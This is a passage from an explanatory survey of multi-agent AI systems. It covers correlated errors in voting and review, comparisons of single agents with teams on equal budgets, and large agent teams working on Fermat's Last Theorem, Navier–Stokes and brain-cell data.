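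The mismatch in those tasks was visible in the reply itself, but agents seem much less inclined to check a claim against its source when the claim looks fine. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs with recent models and found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. In one kind of failure, an agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, and the others stopped trying to access it. These agents worked for different people or organisations and often couldn't see one another's files. Copies of one agent in the same laboratory could check one another's claims more easily, but they would also have less reason to be suspicious.

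### Voting and review by copies

Majority voting filters out fewer mistakes when agents tend to make the same ones. If nine agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

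The standard correction for correlated votes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors and n_eff is the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. Kohli measured ρ at 0.39, which makes nine votes worth 2.2. However many similar judges join, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a thousand votes worth only about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

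Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But models also share mistakes on questions with clearer answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

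Voting among copies of a single model can raise accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of yes-or-no questions, and 10% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap. One copy is right 74% of the time overall. A vote among a thousand copies gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the trap questions wrong, so its accuracy is about 80%, and adding more copies would not raise it.

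Telling copies of a model to reason differently doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues had some success with assigning different roles on school maths, but *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning different strategies to voters did not improve results in a mathematics competition. Discussion can also remove useful disagreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one forecast in which peer criticism eliminated a correct minority view.

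Reviewing has a similar weakness when a model checks its own answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer in the study, but mainly because it rejected so much, including 35% of the correct answers. Only 15% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% for a reviewer from a different model family. Accuracy improved significantly only with the outside reviewer. The self-reviewer's wrong rejections did little damage because the model usually gave the same correct answer again.

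### Containing a cascade

An automatic checker is the best protection where one exists, because a test suite or proof checker isn't prone to the same errors as the model. But it catches only what it tests for. ChatDev's reviewers checked that a chess program compiled but missed that it accepted illegal moves. Agents that write the tests may also build their misunderstandings into them. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness prevent an agent from finishing until a tool has confirmed the result, for example by showing that the alarm the agent was investigating has cleared.

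When no program can check the work, a reviewer can at least start without the author's reasoning in its context window. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this by planting 150 errors in a set of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts. Reviews were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh review could be due to chance. All these scores are low, and a reviewer in a fresh session still has the same weights as the author.

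A team can also record where each claim came from. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits every message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It sends claims that contradict the record back to the agent that wrote them. It either sends claims it can't settle to a verifier or passes them on labeled as uncertain, and other agents can't treat them as established. To save effort, one version fully checks uncertain claims only when they come from influential agents, such as those that write summaries. The program kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

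A record of what each result depends on also shows when five agents are repeating one experiment's result rather than confirming it. If the team later finds that its baseline was contaminated, it can identify and rerun the forty comparisons that used it, instead of doubting all its later work. Someone still has to check the baseline to find the contamination, and this is worth doing before forty agents start work.

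## One agent or many on the same budget

Four agents may beat one simply because they did more work. To find out whether teamwork helped, researchers have to give both sides the same amount of some resource, and which side wins can depend on the resource they choose.

In the earlier example based on Ord's analysis, one agent reaches a target after 800,000 tokens and eight hours, and a team of four reaches it after 1.6 million tokens and four hours. Suppose a million tokens cost $10.

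| Both sides get the same | One agent | Team of four | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time (4 hours) | Half finished | Finished | Team |
| Tokens per agent (400,000) | Half finished | Finished | Team |
| Total tokens (800,000) | Finished | Half finished | One agent |
| Money ($8) | Finished | Half finished | One agent |

Comparing cost can also give a different result from comparing tokens, because models have different prices. If three of the four agents could do the same work on a model that costs a quarter as much, the team would finish for $7. That is less than the single agent costs, though the team would still use more tokens in total.

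Researchers also have to decide how a single agent may use a larger budget. It can spend longer on one attempt, or make several separate attempts and have a vote or a checker pick the answer. *PACE* (2026) uses invented numbers to show how repeated attempts can shrink a team's advantage. The team answers 70% of questions correctly, using 3,600 tokens on each. A single agent answers 60% correctly with one attempt, which takes 500 tokens, and 68% with a vote among three separate attempts, which takes 1,500. The team's lead falls from ten points to two, and the team uses more than twice as many tokens as the vote.

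### 260 experiments with small teams

Kim and colleagues set out to compare teams with single agents on equal budgets. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each of their 260 experiments combined one model, one of six benchmarks and one of five ways to organise the work:

- A single agent works alone for up to ten steps.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
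- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns work to three others, who report only to the lead agent.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate with one another for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also allows some direct messages between the others.

The table shows average success rates for single agents and for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
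|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
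| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The run records help explain the extremes. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary. Financial questions are more natural to divide. One agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations.

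Even on Finance Agent, most of the gain came without coordination. Independent teams, whose agents never communicated, raised the success rate by about 20 points, and centralised teams added only eight more. Three answers joined together may cover more of the points graders look for than one answer does.

The budgets were probably not equal either. Kim and colleagues report matching the total number of steps and tokens, with an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, but single agents averaged 7.2 turns and hybrid teams averaged 44.3. Single agents also had five times as many successes per token. Since the success rates were nearly the same (47% for single agents and 45% for hybrid teams), the hybrid teams must have used almost five times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses are worse than they look and their gains are less impressive.

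The study's error amplification factors are estimates, based on tokens in the run records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors don't compare failure rates, since single agents already failed on 53% of tasks and independent teams can't have failed 17 times as often.

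A simpler measure divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, a ratio of about 1.2, and centralised teams had a ratio of about 1.0. The larger amplification factors had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination. But checking does seem to help. Teams in which a lead agent or peers checked the work made 23% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 5% more.

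### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. A stronger agent leaves less room for improvement, but the coordination overhead stays the same. On SWE-bench Verified, a single GPT-5-nano agent succeeded on 5% of tasks, while teams succeeded on 25–35%. A single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent succeeded on 70%, while teams succeeded on 45–60%.

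The threshold comes from an equation fitted to all the experiments. In this equation, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit falls to zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

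The second number, which measures how the value of a team changes with the strength of the single agent, is also uncertain. It is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the coefficient they cite as still significant in that analysis shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

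Chance probably exaggerates the pattern. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per experiment, so some single agents scored low by luck, which made their teams look better by comparison, and others scored high, which made their teams look worse. The benchmark averages don't follow the rule closely. Teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where single agents were below the threshold, while decentralised teams gained three points on WorkBench, where single agents were well above it.

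The equation correctly predicted the best way to organise the work in 87% of the experiments held back to test it, but it did worse with newer models. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, but a different kind of team did best each time. Newer models can still benefit from working in teams, since Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 36% alone to 50% in a decentralised team.

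The main experiments used teams of three or four agents, and a smaller test went up to nine. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, and they argue that in teams of more than three or four, a fixed budget leaves each agent too few tokens for reasoning. This may be true with a budget of 4,800 tokens, but agents that work for hours have far more tokens to divide. Newer models have since surpassed all those in the study.

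### Does a team just use more tokens?

Anthropic's 2025 multi-agent research system seems to show a much larger benefit, with a 90.2% gain over a single agent on an internal test. The lead agent ran Claude Opus 4 and its subagents ran Claude Sonnet 4, while the single agent ran Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives the example of finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

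But the team also used more tokens. A single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, which gives the figure of 3.75 times. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic has since estimated that a team uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. A fair comparison would have been with one Opus agent given the team's token budget, or with about four separate Opus agents and a way to choose among their answers.

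Anthropic attributes the benefit mainly to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token count alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. This is only a correlation, but later studies have compared teams with single agents on more nearly equal budgets.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents and teams had the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude the question and the final answer. With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of team, in which two agents debated, answered 38.8%. With 10,000, the best teams did about as well as single agents. Teams did better only when the limit was 100 tokens, which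 is too few for useful reasoning.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let C be everything in the single agent's context, M the messages that a team produces from it, and Y the correct answer. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the amount of information C provides about Y. An agent that has C could write the same messages and reason from them as the team would, so an ideal single agent never does worse than the team. But this assumes that one agent can hold the whole context and use it perfectly. The argument also doesn't apply when a team collects information the single agent never had, for example by running more experiments.

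Extra roles can also be useless when only one action is possible at a time. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, compared one agent with a team of three on household tasks in a text-based world. In the team, a planner set goals, an executor acted and a critic suggested corrections. The researchers improved each side's prompts automatically, with the same total number of calls to the model. The team then succeeded on 76.9% of tasks and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task, and its critic never changed the executor's decision. But the model had only seven billion parameters, so the roles might be more useful with a stronger one.

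Zarov and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for the teams they had trained to work as small companies. They made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as a company with eight specialists. On the 11 benchmarks where the company had originally beaten the single agent, the extra tokens gave the single agent about four-fifths of the company's total gain.

### Do agents benefit from fresh context windows?

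Epoch AI argues that a single agent would struggle to use so many tokens well. Its context window may be too small, and even in a large one, similar pieces of code or text can confuse it. Cursor explains its teams' gains similarly. A team avoids these problems because each agent starts with an empty context window and needs to read only what its own part requires.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that an agent can gain very little from working longer. Agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, improved a program for classifying the points of a network. Their average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. For the same number of agent-hours, keeping the best of separate six-hour attempts gave better results than 12-hour attempts.

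Fresh contexts may explain this, but luck may too. Scores after 12 hours had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so keeping the better of two attempts would add nearly seven points on average, even if neither agent worked any better than before.

Tran and Kiela tested the effect of a bad context more directly, by replacing some of its words with random ones. A single agent did better than a team that handled the question in a series of steps when 30% of the text was replaced, but worse when 70% was. When Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. Those sentences are probably closer than random words to the old logs and abandoned ideas that fill an agent's context during research.

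A lone agent can also get a fresh context by saving notes and starting a new session, as Carlini's harness had each agent do after every task. If fresh contexts are the only advantage of using many agents, running them in parallel saves time but doesn't improve the result.

### What teamwork adds

To show that teamwork itself helps, a team has to beat both a single agent with the whole budget and the same number of agents working separately. In the study by Zarov and colleagues, companies of agents beat eight separate agents, with another copy of the model choosing one of their answers, by no more than a point on average across 14 benchmarks. The companies led clearly on a few benchmarks where agents had to divide the work or combine its parts, including by 11.8% on JobBench.

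Teamwork made more difference on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Park and colleagues found that five communicating agents did better than both the best of five separate agents and one agent with five times the usual budget, at every game level after the first. But when the five agents had to share one agent's usual budget, they did worse than a single agent, so working alone was again better on a small budget.

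Wang and colleagues report similar gains on longer tasks. They gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, including writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips, and a program scored every attempt. Teams of ten shared a forum but had no leader or assigned roles. On eight of the 12 tasks, the average team scored higher than the best of ten agents working separately for the same time.

These teams gained from sharing discoveries rather than from dividing up the work in advance. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager who assigned the work, teams did worse than separate agents on three tasks, because workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn directly from one another. A manager may be more useful for a financial report, whose parts are known in advance, than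 for a search in which any agent might find the next improvement.

Copying also makes a team's members more alike, so there is a case for running several teams separately. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N separate attempts is

μ + σa(N)

where a(N) is the average highest value in N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On the network task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. With 100 agents, the formula gives

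- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 82
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92

The separate agents get more chances at an unusually good result, but the teams score much higher on average. In the experiments, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. The formula correctly predicted which side would win on nine of them.

A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it would need a much higher average score to compete. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried such teams, ten teams of ten scored 8–30% higher. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 even scored below the best of 100 separate agents. But the researchers ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times per task. The forum's index also showed agents only the newest posts and those they had not read, so a better forum might have helped the large teams.

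On the same budget, teams of small models could sometimes compete with a much stronger model. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. When the budget covered five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the best Qwen team outscored the best of those agents on four of eight tasks. On a difficult formal proof, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but the best of eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

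## Teams of up to ten thousand agents on problems with automatic checks

The largest teams in these tests had 100 agents. AI companies have run teams ten and even a hundred times as large, most notably on mathematical proofs, which a program can check.

The best-documented case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. An earlier version had a gap that took a year to close. In 11 days, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version that a computer can check in full, which Anthropic published in September 2026.

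The agents had to formalise a known proof by rewriting it for Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a step only if it follows logically from earlier ones. Mathematicians leave out obvious steps and rely on centuries of published results, but a Lean proof must include every step, and Lean's main library, Mathlib, covers only a small part of mathematics. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a community project with the same goal, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

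### How agents can divide a proof

A proof looks like serial work, because each step depends on earlier ones. But an agent can use a theorem before anyone has proved it, as long as its exact statement is fixed. For example, every whole number greater than 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime. If Fermat's equation had a solution for n = 15, it would also have one for n = 5, because a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵. The whole theorem therefore follows from three smaller statements:

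- There is no solution for n = 3.
- There is no solution for n = 4.
- There is no solution when n is a prime number of 5 or more.

Three agents can each try to prove one of these statements while a fourth writes the argument that combines them. The fourth agent puts Lean's placeholder, `sorry`, wherever a proof is missing, and Lean checks the rest. Almost all the difficulty is in the statement about larger primes, which agents have to split many more times.

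The main upfront task is choosing the statements. If one of them is false, the agents who relied on it may have to start again.

### The failed attempts and Prove2Me

Claude's first attempts at the proof failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, still came from these attempts, or roughly 700,000 lines.

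The project succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative work on formal proofs. Tianyi Peng, who now works at Anthropic, had designed the platform with colleagues at Columbia. Work on Prove2Me is divided into cards, each of which holds one theorem statement and its proof, once the platform has accepted it.

Prove2Me links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, in a graph with no loops. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and any other could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on. An agent whose context window had filled up could therefore start afresh and find a useful task without reading the project's history. Anthropic considers the graph particularly helpful in compensating for agents' failing memory and letting them work in parallel.

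The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so agents proving different theorems did not have to edit the same file. This avoided most textual conflicts. The separation also reduces waiting, because a proof that uses a theorem needs only the theorem's statement. Lean doesn't have to recheck that proof when someone changes how the theorem is proved.

To reduce duplicated effort, each statement has a description in ordinary language. An agent could search these descriptions for a result before trying to prove it. Searching the Lean code alone would be less reliable, because two agents can write the same fact in very different ways.

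DAPLab concludes that the agents' working environment matters as much as the model. Its members built Prove2Me, so it has an interest in saying so. The switch to Prove2Me was also not a controlled test, because the researchers introduced a new harness at the same time and the successful run could reuse work from the failed ones. But losing track of unfinished work is the problem a shared graph should solve, so Prove2Me probably explains much of the success.

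### Eleven days in August

The successful run started on 7 August 2026. The agents used about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though Peng occasionally set priorities.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end. At 10 pm on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement. Agents had already written all the later steps using statements that nobody had yet proved, so within seconds the platform marked everything that depended on this last one as proved, including two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem itself.

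The agents were poor at predicting how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. Another step, labelled "weeks", took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because the agent had already proved the hard part for another purpose. Bad estimates can lead a large team to send agents to the wrong parts of the graph or look for ways around a step that is actually easy.

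Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it does not show agents that the statement they are trying to prove is false. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone started proving it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. On the ninth day, agents corrected a false statement and finished the whole branch containing it in less than three hours. The reviewers ran on the same model as the agents whose work they checked, so copies of a model can catch at least some of one another's mistakes. It is unclear how often they missed mistakes, because the timeline includes only selected episodes, mostly chosen by Claude.

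Only about 800 of the 30,300 finished theorems, or less than 3%, were not needed for the final proof, which suggests that the agents wasted little work. However, this count leaves out attempts that never produced an accepted proof. It also excludes about 533,000 supporting lemmas inside the proof files, where several agents could have proved the same small fact without anyone noticing. When the run ended, an agent estimated that combining all the files into a single Lean program would take about a week of removing duplicates.

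Combining the work also took time because Prove2Me had checked each card separately. The team still had to recompile the whole tree and make sure that no theorem depended on itself through a chain of other theorems. The 11 days do not include this final check.

### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer it. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. This team began with only one level of management, whereas Cursor's planners could start further planners.

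Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of a shared git repository. It submitted finished proofs to the repository, and an automatic grader checked them. The researchers had first put all the agents on one machine, but with 100 agents, more than half of the runs exhausted the machine's memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them.

A shared database replaced Prove2Me's graph. The agents used it to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, much as Anthropic's 16 compiler agents had claimed tasks with text files. A database can handle many such claims at once. It also reduced the lead agent's work, because the helpers could look up one another's results directly.

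| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Wall-clock time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Database, git and a lead agent |
| Starting material | The theorem, existing libraries and work from failed attempts | The theorem, 59 milestones, definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |
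| Steering | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but the extra agents don't account for all of the speedup. The second team also had a newer model, 47 lemmas already proved in the first run, and 59 milestones that left the agents less planning to do, which is the hardest part of a proof to divide. These advantages would have helped a team of any size. The first team had Prove2Me and a researcher's guidance, but the second team's advantages seem larger, so adding agents alone would probably have produced a smaller speedup.

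The same differences make it hard to compare token use. The larger team used a third as many tokens, so any increase in coordination overhead was smaller than the reduction from the better model, the supplied lemmas and the shorter proof. Its proof was a seventh as long, though, so it used about 2.3 times as many tokens per line. Coordination may explain some of that increase, but a short proof can also need more thought per line than a long one, and about 2.5 million lines of the first proof were boilerplate.

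Token counts also give a rough idea of how busy the agents were. The 1,000 agents wrote an average of about 70,000 output tokens an hour each. Even if the first team had as many as 99 agents, they averaged about 230,000 each. Slower text generation probably doesn't explain the gap, since Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The agents in the larger team may have spent more time waiting for Lean, for the lead or for a suitable task, or the computers running the model may not have been able to serve 1,000 agents at full speed.

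In the second run, a newer model could organise the work with general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me, which fits the trend away from detailed harnesses. However, the list of milestones gave this team part of what the first team had to build up in Prove2Me's graph.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI has used an even larger team on an unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settles one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems.

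OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas and had about 10,000 agents running at once. Keeping the groups apart at first presumably limited the convergence seen in smaller teams.

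An earlier success helped too. Nearly 100 agents had taken about 50 hours to solve a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Unlike the Fermat agents, which could check each small theorem as they went, these agents presumably had to judge many unfinished arguments themselves.

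Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If the 10,000 agents in the successful group sent all the messages, each sent about three an hour. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged even one direct message. The agents sent an average of more than 500 messages a minute, too many for each to follow even in a shared forum, so a team of this size can work only if each agent ignores nearly everything the others write.

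OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI found out about progress he and Levent Alpöge had made and adopted their method, and that OpenAI denies this.

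Comparing the two successes doesn't show how much the extra agents helped, or whether a team of 1,000 would have found the same Navier–Stokes proof a few days later. The Euler team did about 5,000 agent-hours of work, while 10,000 agents running for the full 88 hours on Navier–Stokes would have done 880,000. But Navier–Stokes is the harder problem, and the agents working on it started with the Euler solution.

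### Thousands of agents on brain-cell data

Some research divides into parts that hardly depend on one another, unlike a proof, whose parts have to fit together exactly. OpenAI's October 2026 project on brain cells is an example. The biotechnology company PerturbAI had created an atlas of more than 7.7 million cells that shows what happens in mouse brains when researchers disrupt each of 1,947 genes linked to disease. OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research had 1,946 agents connect these results with the scientific literature. The agents took 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026).

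In the system described in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), agents separately analysed how cells responded and searched for relevant papers. The system then combined their findings into a map linking genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible biological mechanisms. An agent studying one gene needs to know little about another agent's gene until the findings are combined, so the agents can do most of the work without communicating.

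If all 1,946 agents worked for the full 32 minutes, they did about 1,040 hours of work, which would take one agent 43 days. But a single agent might not repeat all that work, so these figures don't show that the team was nearly 2,000 times as fast. The researchers did try a single agent, but it did a much smaller job, citing 11 sources with the largest workload while the team cited more than 700. The project estimated from assumed reading times that a person would need months to a year.

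No program could check these results, so experts compared 20 pairs of reports, one from the team and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the team's report in 45 of 60 judgments and the single agent's in ten, with five ties. The team's reports were evidently more convincing, but only laboratory experiments can show whether their explanations are right. Researchers have yet to test the link one report suggested between cholesterol transport and the death of nerve cells. PerturbAI had needed months to produce the atlas, so the agents sped up only one stage of a much longer project.

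爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026) describes two other projects that divided their work in a similar way. At Stanford, researchers assigned each of about 50,000 clinical trials to a separate agent and then combined the findings. At Anthropic, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unfamiliar systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems, then to 20. One agent noticed a regular pattern of repeats beside a candidate, similar to the pattern in the bacterial defence system CRISPR. People did all the laboratory work that followed and still don't know what the system does.

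### How much the number of agents mattered

Thousands of agents can clearly finish hard work together, but a single large run can't show how many of them were necessary. The second Fermat run took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours. If 100 agents could have finished it in 30 hours, the other 900 added almost nothing. If 100 agents would have needed 12 days, all 1,000 were about equally useful.

Well-known successes may also make large teams look more effective than they are, because companies have more reason to publicise a solved problem than an unsolved one. OpenAI first set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and several others, then concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the Euler result made that problem look the most promising.

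Repeating the second Fermat run with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would give a much better answer. Every team would need the same model, milestones and lemmas. Every agent would need its own machine, so that the smaller teams didn't fail for lack of memory. Each team size would need several runs, since one team might find a short route by luck. At Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million output tokens, the two billion output tokens in the original run would cost about $80,000. Input tokens would cost extra, but the test would probably still cost far less than OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

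## Groups of agents doing open-ended research

Lean can check every step of a proof, but most research has no equivalent. Suppose a team of agents has to explain why a language model makes mistakes when it adds long numbers. A program can confirm that an experiment ran and that the reported numbers match its output, but the agents have to judge for themselves whether they chose a useful question, interpreted the results correctly and found an explanation worth building on. One agent's poor judgment can misdirect the others.

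Du and Chung (2026) point out in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that agents may disagree with human researchers about what matters, and may choose questions because they are easy. Researchers call this preference for easy questions the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the questions from three recent machine-learning papers, without the answers or internet access, and counted how many of each paper's ten to twelve main findings the teams rediscovered. Teams of six agents in Station, a simulated research community where agents choose their own questions and publish papers for one another, rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Teams using OpenAI's Codex, in which a lead agent assigns the work, rediscovered 15.4%. Both had the same amount of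 time for experiments, but the Station teams used models from three companies and the Codex teams used models from only one, so central planning isn't necessarily why the Codex teams did worse.

The Station agents were better at making a first finding than at developing it. One of the papers shows that a program trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. The agents could usually find where the program represented its future moves, but they struggled to change its plans by altering those representations. An author of that paper also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they concentrated on minor details.

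Du and Chung improved the results with two rules. Each agent had to stay with its chosen question for a fixed period, and every 50 rounds it had to reconsider its direction, often by asking whether human researchers would find the work important. Without these rules, the teams recovered 57.9% of the findings about the game-playing program instead of 75.8%. The drop was especially large for findings that built on earlier ones.

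### A community of 936 agents

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues tried open-ended research on a much larger scale in *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026). For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a chat workspace and a preprint server for their papers. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that people provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments used fairly small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

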